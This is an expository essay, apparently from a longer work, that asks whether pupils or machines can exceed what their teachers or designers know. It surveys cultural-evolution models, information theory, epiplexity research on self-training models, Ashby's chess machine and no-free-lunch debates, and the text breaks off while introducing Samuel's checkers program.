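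In 1818 Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher in exile, took a post in Louvain, in what is now Belgium. Many of his students spoke no French, and he spoke no Flemish. Through an interpreter, he told them to learn the French text of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* using a facing translation. He later asked them to write in French about what they had read, expecting terrible blunders. According to Jacques Rancière's *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), they wrote as well as many French people would have.

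Jacotot knew French, though he had explained none of it. He went on to teach painting and the piano, at which he was incompetent. Rancière argues that students already have the intelligence to learn, and a teacher only has to make them use it. An illiterate father can ask his child what is on the page, what the child makes of it and where it says so. He can often tell whether the child has paid attention, even though he cannot tell whether the child has read a word correctly.

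Rancière was mainly making a political argument about equality, and he gives no test results or comparison with students who had an ordinary teacher, so we should be cautious about how well the method worked. Even if the story is true in every detail, the students still got their French from Fénelon and his translator, who were another source, like the father's book of master games.

### What teachers know and how pupils score

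These stories can't show how much a teacher's knowledge usually matters. This is hard to measure because knowledgeable teachers tend to work in better schools with better-prepared children. If we simply compared students' results, we would credit the teachers for much that they did not do.

Johannes Metzler and Ludger Woessmann addressed this problem in *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement* (2012). Peru had tested sixth-grade pupils and their teachers in both mathematics and reading, and in many small schools the same teacher taught both subjects to the only class in the grade. Metzler and Woessmann asked whether pupils did better in mathematics, relative to reading, when their teacher did too. A child's family income, general ability and liking for the teacher affect both subjects, so comparing the two largely removes their influence.

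After correcting for measurement error in the tests, Metzler and Woessmann estimated that a one standard deviation increase in a teacher's knowledge of mathematics raises pupils' mathematics scores by about 9 percent of a standard deviation. Replacing an average teacher with one who knows more mathematics than about 84 percent of colleagues would therefore lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The effect in reading was much smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

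Eric Hanushek, Marc Piopiunik and Simon Wiederhold compared 31 countries in *The Value of Smarter Teachers* (2019). They took teachers' numeracy and literacy skills from an international survey of adults, and pupils' results from the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. Where teachers' skills were one standard deviation higher, pupils scored 10 to 15 percent of a standard deviation higher. The survey did not cover the pupils' own teachers, so the researchers used the typical skill of teachers in each country. Countries also differ in many other ways, and the researchers partly dealt with this by comparing mathematics with reading within each country, as Metzler and Woessmann had done within each classroom.

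So it helps to have a teacher who knows the subject, at least in mathematics. This is some evidence that teachers pass on what they know, but not that their knowledge limits what pupils can learn. Both studies estimate how much pupils' scores rise with their teachers' knowledge, and scores could rise this way whether or not some pupils eventually overtook their teachers. Most sixth-graders know less mathematics than their teachers, so they have not yet reached any limit that the teachers' knowledge might set. To test for such a limit, researchers would have to follow the few pupils who come close to their teacher's level and see whether they stop there.

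### When a copy beats the original

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a skill that people learn by copying. The typical copier does much worse than the person they copy, yet the skill can improve from one generation to the next. This challenges the view that someone who merely copies a skill can do no better than the person who has it, and that pupils therefore overtake their teachers only when they have books, other teachers or unusual talent.

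In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most fail to match that person, and the most common result falls short by an amount α (alpha). The copies also vary, by an amount β (beta), because people draw different conclusions from watching the same thing. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve in which most copies bunch together below the original while a long tail stretches upwards. The learners then become the next generation's models, and everyone copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is:

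mean change = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The number ε (epsilon) is a mathematical constant of about 0.577, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners.

Suppose we can score a skill such as net-making in points, with α at 5 points and β at 1. The average copy is then worse than the original by α − εβ, or about 4.4 points, and only about one copy in 149 is better. A group of ten learners loses about 2.1 points per generation, but a group of 1,000 gains about 2.5. This is because the best copy is likely to be better when there are more copies, and the next generation can learn from that one and ignore the rest.

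To find the break-even point, we set the change to zero and solve for N:

N* = exp(α/β − ε) = exp(5 − 0.577) ≈ 83

With 83 learners, the chance that any of them beats the original is only about 43 percent. The best learner still matches the original on average, because the shortfalls are usually small while the gains can be large.

Variation helps in this model, because if everyone makes the same mistake, a large group is barely better than a small one. Henrich attributes most improvement to lucky errors and occasional experiments, so a learner can discover a better technique that nobody knew before, including the original expert. However, somebody has to notice that the technique is better, and Henrich assumes that learners always identify the best person correctly.

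Henrich developed the model to explain a loss of skill. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools became rarer there and vanished about 3,500 years ago, and when Europeans arrived the islanders had only about 24 kinds of tool, compared with hundreds on the mainland. (He also thought that they had given up fishing, which some archaeologists dispute.) He estimated that about 800 Tasmanians might learn a given craft. By his formula, that many learners could sustain a skill if its α/β was below about 7.3, but harder skills would decay. This might explain why stone tools, which are easier to copy, improved slightly over the same period.

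Laboratory experiments give the general idea some support. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people build paper aeroplanes or spaghetti towers in small groups, replacing members one at a time. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the results improved over successive attempts, even though each new person had no more time than the last. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains in which each newcomer could learn from one predecessor with chains in which five newcomers could learn from five predecessors. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the chains with five did markedly better on complex tasks such as tying knots. In the experiment described in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could.

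A technique can improve as it passes along a chain of people who have no accurate idea of why it works, provided that they copy the successful versions, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments.

The evidence on group size is less clear. *Small steps for mankind* calls it contradictory, and *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* questions whether we can learn much about large populations from laboratory results with a few people. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that Dwight Read pointed to small populations that had kept very complex technology. Henrich (2006) replied to him in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*.

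*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes a suggestion by Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien that the effect may be an artifact of assuming a lopsided curve and a strong preference for the most skilled model. If we keep the same average shortfall and the same spread but use the ordinary bell curve, which has a much thinner upper tail, the break-even point in the example rises from 83 learners to roughly 2,000. That could rule out the effect as an explanation of what happened on one island. But the teacher's skill is still not a ceiling, because the best of enough copies still beats the original. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) adds that population matters much less if complexity means how much the parts of a technique depend on one another, rather than how hard the technique is to copy.

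Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the most thorough case against the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that the Tasmanian evidence does not fit it, and that people in small societies mostly do not seek out the best practitioner, with many learning chiefly from their parents. Henrich had allowed for some of this, and found that it slows the change without moving the break-even point, as long as people still learn partly from the best. But when Vaesen and colleagues simulated societies in which children learn only from a parent, or in which people copy whatever is most common, larger populations had no advantage.

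This is a serious objection to Henrich's account of prehistory, and it also shows how much the father in our example gives up by keeping his child at home. In a thousand such households, a few children would probably become better than their fathers, but no child would ever see another family's improvement. Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model treats a person's skill as fixed once the copying is over, whereas much research finds that skill depends heavily on practice. A child who has copied her father's chess badly can still improve by practising.

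## Can computation add information?

According to the no-gain premise, working on what a creator put in cannot yield more than the creator put in. A child who practises chess alone gets nothing from outside, so if she improves, the premise is false in at least one sense. Two theorems, one about probabilities and one about computer programs, seem to prove the premise. Both are correct, but they may not apply to the kind of knowledge that helps someone win at chess.

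### What no processing can recover

The data processing inequality concerns mutual information, a quantity from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The mutual information of X and Y, or I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that X influences Y, and that somebody then makes Z out of Y without looking at X again. The theorem is:

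I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose the father tosses a fair coin to decide who plays White and notes the result in his diary, but gets it wrong one time in ten. When a report of a fair toss is wrong with probability p, the mutual information is:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p at 0.1, the diary holds 0.53 bits about the toss. Years later the child copies out the diary and also gets one entry in ten wrong. An entry in her copy is wrong when either the original entry or her copying was wrong, but not both. This happens 18 percent of the time, so her copy holds only 0.32 bits. More careful copying could raise this to 0.53 bits, but no higher.

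The proof is short. Anything Z reveals about X came through Y, so someone who has both Y and Z knows no more about X than someone who has only Y. Someone who has only Z cannot know more than someone who has both, and therefore cannot know more about X than someone who has only Y.

If the father never noted the toss, and nothing else in the diary depends on it, the mutual information between the diary and the toss is zero. The child can reread the diary for years, or train a neural network on it, and her guess about the toss will still be right half the time.

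The other theorem concerns single objects, such as a text or a computer file, and does not need probabilities. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of an object x by the length of the shortest program that prints it, or K(x). A billion zeros have very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. For any procedure f that a computer can carry out:

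K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the procedure f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x or f. The inequality holds because joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with a little code to connect them, gives a program that prints f(x). The shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than this combined program.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits the mathematician Leonid Levin with a closer counterpart to Shannon's inequality: no deterministic procedure can increase the information that one string of symbols holds about another by more than a constant. Adding randomness barely helps. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the chance of gaining d bits this way is at most about 2⁻ᵈ, ignoring a constant factor. That is the chance of guessing d coin tosses correctly, or about one in a million for 20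 tosses.

### Which knowledge the theorems cover

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply Shannon's inequality to language models that train on their own output. They treat the ability the model is meant to acquire as X. In each round, the model generates data from its current weights and is then trained on that data, which produces new weights. If nothing else in the loop depends on X, the new weights cannot hold more information about X than the old ones. They call this Generative Containment and note that its assumption fails if the loop includes outside data or a check against the true answers.

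This is a proven form of the no-gain premise, but how much it rules out depends on X. If X is a list of coin tosses, the limit is real. If X is the best move in every chess position, the rules of the game already determine X, so it has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense. The mutual information between X and anything else, including the father's brain or the world champion's, is therefore zero. The inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so we can't use it to determine who plays better.

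People who know the rules are still unsure about the best move. Shannon's theory doesn't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assigns probability one to whatever follows from what is given. Its mathematics includes the assumption Turing complained about, that whoever knows a fact knows its consequences.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues with a system called R-Zero shows the difference. One model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times. The second model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so nobody tells it which answers are right. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose until the fourth round but had dropped substantially by the fifteenth. The theorem doesn't explain the rise. It doesn't predict the fall either, because it allows information to be lost but doesn't require it.

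### A short program and a strong player

Suppose a program becomes very good at a game by playing against itself for a month. The program, including the rules of the game and the starting number for its random choices, takes up 100 kilobytes. The finished player is a 100-megabyte file of weights. Anyone who has the program can reproduce the file exactly by running it for a month, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 100 kilobytes, plus a few bits to specify when to stop. By this measure, the month of play added almost no information.

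But somebody who wants a strong opponent tonight needs the file rather than the program. Kolmogorov's measure doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on a program's length, not its running time.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start from this puzzle. Their main example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing itself, without learning from human games. They argue that the usual theories get such cases wrong because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

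Mathematics provides a more extreme case. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* describes a short program that goes through every possible text and keeps those accepted by Lean, a proof-checking language. Given enough time, this program would print every theorem that Lean can check. Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, so we know the program would eventually have found one too. By Kolmogorov's measure, the first such proof it printed would be hardly more complex than Lean and the statement of the hypothesis combined. For years, mathematicians had computers that could run this program, but they were no closer to a proof because the search would have outlasted the solar system.

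Even some sceptics accept this distinction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a model cannot improve itself just by learning to reproduce its own output. They regard the two theorems as setting a limit that no method can exceed. But they add that, with finite resources, different search procedures can make different parts of the same information accessible.

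### Information for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues define information relative to an observer who has only a certain amount of computing time, T. Imagine that somebody wants to send a friend some data, X, in as few bits as possible. She can first send a program, P, that assigns a probability to every possible set of data. She then sends the data in a code that uses few bits for whatever P considers likely. On average, the whole message takes this many bits:

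|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average length of the coded data. She may use only programs that run within the time limit. Let P* be the program that makes the total as small as possible. Then:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure the observer can find in the data. Time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to that observer.

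Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a bent coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. A program for a fair coin might take 20 bits, and the tosses would then take another 1,000, for a total of 1,020. A program for the bent coin might take 50 bits, but the tosses would then take only about 469, for a total of about 519. If no other program gives a smaller total, the data have an epiplexity of 50 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 469 bits. Tosses of a fair coin and a string that just repeats 01 would both have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the smallest total for each.

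With these definitions, computation can add information, and Finzi and colleagues prove it for pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. ("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the seed.) If the seed has k bits and the output has n, then the gain in time-bounded entropy satisfies:

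H(output) − H(seed) > n − k − nε − c

The number ε is the tiny advantage that an efficient test might have over guessing, and c is again a constant. Suppose a generator turns 256 random bits into a million bits. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But an observer who cannot break the generator has to treat the output as nearly a million bits of randomness.

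The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Much of modern cryptography assumes this too, but nobody has proved it.

A student would learn nothing from this kind of added information. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of such a generator has almost no epiplexity, because the observer can find no pattern in it. So the theorem shows that computation can add information for a limited observer, but not that it can add anything worth learning.

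Their mathematical results about structure are much weaker. Under a similar assumption, they prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which grows very slowly. The proof doesn't identify any such data. They also think there is probably no general limit on how much structure a short program can produce beyond its own length, but they haven't proved this. The case that computation can create structure worth learning therefore depends mostly on experiments.

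### Three rules for a row of cells

One of these experiments uses elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off, that all change together at every step. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are just 256 possible rules, and three of them show very different behaviour:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state.
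- Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's state, but reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on.
- Under rule 54, a cell switches if at least one of its neighbours is on.

Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells and applied one rule 48 times. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

Rule 15 is easy to predict. Each step moves the pattern one cell to the right and flips the value of every cell, so after 48 steps the pattern has moved 48 cells and is otherwise unchanged. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. With rule 30 the models made no progress. They could predict the last row no better than chance, so the data had the maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity.

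Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly with more computing power. The rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model that learns to recognise them can predict part of the result. Although the rule takes one line to state, its data had a good deal of epiplexity as well as some randomness.

All three rules are about equally short and ran for the same number of steps. So computation does not automatically add structure, and whether it does depends largely on the computation.

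The measured amounts are rough estimates. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training. For each example, they take the network's error when it first saw the example and subtract the fully trained network's error on the same example. They then add up these differences. The total is small if the network learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. They admit that this method is not rigorous. Their more careful method typically gives figures several times smaller but usually ranks data sets similarly.

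In another experiment with rule 54, some models could work out the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing power, this did worse than predicting the last row directly. Above a certain threshold, it suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. These models had probably learned the rule itself and could apply it 48 times, so they no longer needed information about travelling patterns.

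Chess principles are probably similar. Advice such as putting rooks behind passed pawns helps players only because they cannot calculate to the end of the game. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related point that a risk model can learn a lot from the prices in simulated market crashes, but the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply if the model already has the simulator's code.

### Is the added structure useful?

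Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract from data, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not measure whether this structure will help with any particular task. For example, learning the patterns of rule 54 would not necessarily make someone good at chess.

They tested the connection on chess games from the website Lichess. Some models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others saw the final position first. The games were the same, so Shannon's theory counts the same information in both versions. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to work out the moves from the position, and the version with the position first had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which side stood better, but no better at solving chess puzzles. (Other experiments in the paper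 show models learning to infer hidden causes, a skill that the process generating the data never used.)

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) followed up on the original paper in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Andrew Gordon Wilson worked on both papers. The researchers call the idea that data with more epiplexity produce more widely capable models "largely untested". They trained small language models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average scores on other tasks. With only five data points, this is barely statistically significant. When they used epiplexity to choose the training text for a larger model, its average accuracy was 43.3 percent, compared with 42.2 percent without selection and 42.8 percent with the best earlier method.

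They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text that another copy of GPT-2 had generated. This raised its average score on a set of language tests from 73.9 to 76.7, though it had seen no additional human text before the usual fine-tuning for each test. Most of the gain did not depend on the epiplexity measure, since text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0. When both models started from random weights, the score did not improve. GPT-2 had already learned a great deal from human text, and further computation seems to have made some of it more usable. The random models had learned nothing and had no rules of a game to work from, so further computation had nothing to make more usable.

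More independent evidence comes from *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which compared 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Models trained on data with more epiplexity were generally better at predicting ordinary text afterwards (rank correlation 0.64). But the measure was worse at choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches, a program from an earlier round produced data with more epiplexity than the final program did, although the final program gave better results.

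Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measured epiplexity (the amount of learnable structure) while a model set itself programming problems and tried to solve them. They agree that such a loop creates no new information in Shannon's sense, but argue that it can turn what looked like noise into something the model can learn. In their experiment, epiplexity fluctuated widely from round to round instead of growing steadily, and the model got worse at solving problems. They warn that the measure "isn't yet widely validated" and cannot replace tests of how well a model does its task.

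Epiplexity is a promising measure, but researchers have tested it mostly on small models, and it may turn out to be a poor guide to which data are worth having. The case against the no-gain premise doesn't depend on it, because the self-playing program wins more games after its month of practice than it did at the start, even if nobody finds a good way to measure what it gained.

### Facts and consequences

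A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, given everything else a person knows. Examples are the result of an unrecorded coin toss and the name of the winner of yesterday's chess tournament. The no-gain premise is true for such facts. However intelligent someone is, they can learn a contingent fact only by observing something or hearing from somebody who did.

The consequences of what somebody knows are different, because they could not have been otherwise. They include the 10,000th prime, the theorems of arithmetic and the best move in a chess position. In the implied sense of "know", anyone who knows the rules already knows all their consequences. The no-gain premise is then true, but it still allows the child to work out every good move. In the explicit sense, the premise is false, because a limited reasoner can know far more after a month of thinking than before.

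Contingent facts have consequences too. The distances between 40 cities are contingent facts, and together they determine the shortest round trip through all of them. There are about 10⁴⁶ possible routes, so someone who compiled a table of the distances probably doesn't know which is shortest. A computer with a good method can find it from the table alone. But computation on the table can't reveal that a bridge collapsed this morning.

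Time and method limit how many consequences a reasoner can work out, but the two theorems don't. The models trained on rule 30 had all the information they needed to predict the last row, yet they made no progress.

Most practical skills require both knowledge that can be worked out from existing data and knowledge that takes new observation. A medical researcher who never ran another experiment might still notice that two old trials together suggest a treatment nobody has thought of. But she could not work out how patients will react to a drug if their reaction doesn't follow from existing data.

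## How trial and selection outdo the designer

A researcher who wants to know how patients react to a new drug gives it to some of them and looks at the results. A child or a machine can also try things and keep whatever works, even if the creator doesn't know in advance how the trials will come out. The results are then a source besides the creator, so the no-other-source premise (the creation gets nothing from anywhere else) is false.

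### Ashby's chess machine

W. Ross Ashby, who came up with the bad chess player and his hopes for his child, made this argument about machines in a short talk in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, where the founders of cybernetics met. The same year he published a longer paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He said "outplay" rather than "beat" because a machine can beat its designer just by calculating further ahead. To rule this out, he supposed that the designer and the machine both see only three moves ahead. Each then has to judge whether the resulting position is good, and the machine can win only by judging better.

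A mediocre player can't build such a machine by giving it his own rules for judging positions, because it will judge as badly as he does. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes the same point about moves: if the programmer specifies all the good ones, the computer can be no better than its designer. He could let the machine experiment with variations on his rules, but he would choose the variations and leave out any that seemed absurd to him. Some of the best play seems absurd to a mediocre player, so he would exclude some of the rules the machine most needs.

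Ashby's solution was to take candidate rules from a random source, such as the electrical noise in a vacuum tube. Nearly all of them will be terrible, but the source has no bias against rules the designer would have rejected. The machine plays games with each candidate and keeps those that win. Keeping only the candidates that pass a test is called selection. The designer has to be able to recognise checkmate, but not a good rule for judging positions.

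Two engineers objected at the conference. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Norbert Wiener during the war, and Jerome Wiesner of MIT argued that randomness adds no information and that a machine could do just as well by going through the possibilities systematically.

They were right about randomness. The noise in a vacuum tube has nothing to do with chess, and a machine that tried every rule in alphabetical order would also reach the ones its designer had dismissed. But this does not show that the designer's knowledge limits the machine. Ashby's argument requires a supply of candidates that the designer's opinions have not filtered, which an alphabetical list provides as well as noise does, and a test that does not depend on those opinions either. The machine learns about chess from the results of the games.

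Random choice also has practical advantages. *Why Be Random?* argues that a random device helps an agent with limited memory, even if the agent could work out the best action without effort. Gaines (1974), in *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems*, describes a control problem that no machine with a fixed number of states can solve without a random element, though a simple machine can solve it with one. These advantages help in running a search, but they do not make the noise a source of knowledge about chess.

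*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints Ashby's papers on the subject, summarises his conclusion that a machine able to use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in. Ashby counts the builder and the environment together as the true designer of such a machine. Descartes could have accepted this, since his principle concerned the total cause.

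It is harder to say which premise fails in chess. A machine that plays only itself gets no information from outside, so the no-gain premise fails, as it does for the child who practises alone. But a machine that plays strangers, or flies an aircraft through real weather, gets results that nobody could deduce from what the designer supplied, so the no-other-source premise fails outright.

### Amplifying a choice

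Ashby returned to the subject in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he first argued that new ideas are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could have been any of 50, then 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. The molecules in a cubic centimetre of air collide and turn left or right. Ashby calculated that if we read these turns as binary digits, the air produces the equation more than 100,000 times a second. It produces the false equation cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. A child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing down the false versions.

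If getting an answer is a matter of selection, a machine that selects well solves problems. Ashby then considered what he called a well-known argument that somebody has to design the machine, so it can select only what the designer made it to select and can do no more than the designer can. This argument combines the transfer premise and the no-other-source premise.

He compared it to what medieval engineers must often have said about levers and pulleys, that a machine worked by a man can't give out more work than he puts in, so no machine can amplify his power. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory moving. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but the two amounts of energy are separate, and the second can be far larger.

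Ashby thought that selection could also take place in two stages, with a small choice setting off a much larger one. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then picks out the stones. Or suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then has to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

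The example is sound, but the directory supplies most of the information. Without it, a secretary who dialled numbers at random and never repeated any would need about 25,000 calls on average. Similarly, the energy in the coal did not come from the stoker. In both cases, a person contributes a little and draws on a second source that contributes much more. Ashby accepted this, writing in his 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?* that brains and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. So his amplifier does not get something from nothing, but his critic was wrong to assume that everything must come from the designer.

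Ashby had already built a machine on this principle, called the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that all affected one another, and four needles that had to stay near the centre. Whenever a needle strayed, the machine changed its own connections, using values from a table of random numbers, until all four were back near the centre. A bystander could rewire it at will, and it would usually find a new arrangement that worked. The table allowed about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which of them would restore the balance. Still, the task was modest and the number of combinations small.

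### The cost of search

Most interesting problems have far more possible answers. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each of which could take any of 100 values. If only complete combinations can be tested, trying them all takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ tests, a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. At one test per second this would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and testing a million million per second would hardly help. But if each component can be tested separately, the search needs at most 100 tests for each component, or 100,000 in all, which takes a little over a day at one test per second.

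Even this is not the minimum. If every test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, about 6,600 would be enough, because 2 to that power is roughly 100¹⁰⁰⁰. Real problems lie somewhere between the extremes, and Ashby described several things that bring the cost down:

- A searcher can work on a model instead of the real thing. Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, where searching the sky by telescope might have taken a lifetime.
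- Small changes often have small effects, so a searcher can sample a few possibilities and move in whichever direction looks better.
- Past experience shows where good answers tend to be. In one of Ashby's examples this reduces the average number of tries from 3.6 to 2.4.

He thought chess was an unusually awkward case. Moving a rook one square can turn a won position into a lost one, so the value of a position often jumps, while most natural quantities change smoothly. He was more hopeful about economics, and imagined a machine that would find a form of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. He believed that social systems often split into parts that people can adjust separately, but admitted that nobody had properly explored the question.

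If Ashby is right, a designer can get more out of a search than he knows, but the search may take too long to be practical. To shorten it, someone has to find a way to divide up the problem, or a measure that improves before the whole answer is right. His critics' best argument concerns this requirement.

### Does somebody have to pay?

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved their "no free lunch" theorems. The basic theorem is that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, as long as none tests the same candidate twice. So a method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than random guessing on others.

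In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, Häggström explains why the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. Averaging over all possible problems is the same as assuming that each candidate's score is drawn independently at random. The scores seen so far then don't help predict the next one, so it doesn't matter which candidate the method tests next. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck. It takes 26.5 cards on average to find it, whatever order you turn them over in.

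William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of an intelligent maker), and the engineer Robert Marks have built a more general argument on this theorem. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure how much help a search has had. If p is the chance that blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the actual search succeeds, then:

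active information = log₂(q / p)

In one of their examples, a burglar has time for eight tries at a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. His chance of opening it is 8 in 100,000. If he gets a correct tip that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and his chance is 32 times better. Since 32 is 2⁵, the tip gives him five bits of information. If the tip is false and the digits are all odd, he has no chance.

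They argue that this information always has to come from somewhere, usually from a programmer who may not notice supplying it. The programmer can't get around this by searching for a good search method. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) prove that, under their assumptions, finding such a method blindly is at least as hard as the original problem. In a related result, *The Famine of Forte* (2016) shows that at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of possible search strategies have an advantage of b bits, which is about one in a million at 20 bits.

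The mathematics is not really in dispute, but it assumes a world that resembles a shuffled deck, and ours plainly doesn't. Häggström points out that if it did, changing a single letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters. In reality, similar causes tend to have similar effects. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems "misguided" for any real situation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds evidence from machine learning that the data sets people care about compress very well, whereas almost no data of the kind the theorem assumes could be compressed much.

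Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, give the example of a DNA sequence 1,000 letters long, which has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it in one letter. A simple climber examines them all, moves to the fittest if it is an improvement, and repeats. They calculate that even one step makes the climber about 3,001 times as likely to hit the best sequence as a single random draw. This comparison is too generous to the climber, which has examined 3,001 sequences. A blind searcher who made that many draws would have about the same chance. If neighbouring sequences had unrelated fitnesses, climbing would gain nothing over blind search.

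Their better argument is that the fitnesses are related. Distant parts of a physical system mostly have weak effects on each other, so two harmful changes are usually worse than one, and two helpful changes are usually better than one. In the extreme case, every letter would contribute to fitness separately, and the climb would be Ashby's search by components. A random sequence would have about 250 of its 1,000 letters right. The climber would correct one letter per step and reach the best sequence after about 750 steps and 2.25 million tests, whereas blind search would need around 10⁶⁰² tests.

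Dembski asks in reply who arranged for the world to be so convenient. Felsenstein and English answer that this is a question for cosmologists. Whoever is right, the designer of a chess machine did not arrange the world and need not know the details of its arrangement. He may choose a hill-climbing method because such methods have often worked. Dembski and Marks would count this choice as knowledge of the problem, and to some extent it is. But a person can know that a landscape has hills without knowing where any of them are. The number of bits Dembski and Marks assign to a successful search measures how much it improved on blind guessing, and this can be far more than anyone knew when the search began.

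One of Dembski and Marks's own examples shows when their objection does succeed. A computer has to guess a phrase of 28 characters, each a letter or a space. Blind guessing would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts. If somebody tells the computer after each attempt which characters are right, it can work out the phrase in at most 26 attempts by trying the same letter in every place and then moving on to the next. Dembski and Marks are right that the information came from outside the search, because whoever marks the characters must already know the phrase. If all successful searches were like this, no machine could find an answer that its helpers did not have.

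In chess, nobody has to know the best move to see who won. The rules of a game can act as a verifier, which is any means of distinguishing a good answer from a bad one without producing the good one. A similar difference between checking an answer and producing one explains an exchange recalled in the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*. A critic of evolutionary programs insisted that one of them only repeated what its programmer had put in, but he failed to find the solution that the program had found.

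According to Mind Matters, Dembski's principle is that a system can solve a complex problem only if the necessary information is already inside it or within its reach. Mind Matters concedes the main point by allowing for access, because the father's argument for a limit required the system to contain the information. If access is enough, the child can get the information by playing chess with someone.

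### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an early demonstration. Wiener and Samuel agreed that it had learned but disagreed about what this meant. As Wiener noted, nobody can follow every line of play to the end, so the program had to judge positions much as a limited human player does. Samuel explained in his 1959 paper how the program improved its judgement.

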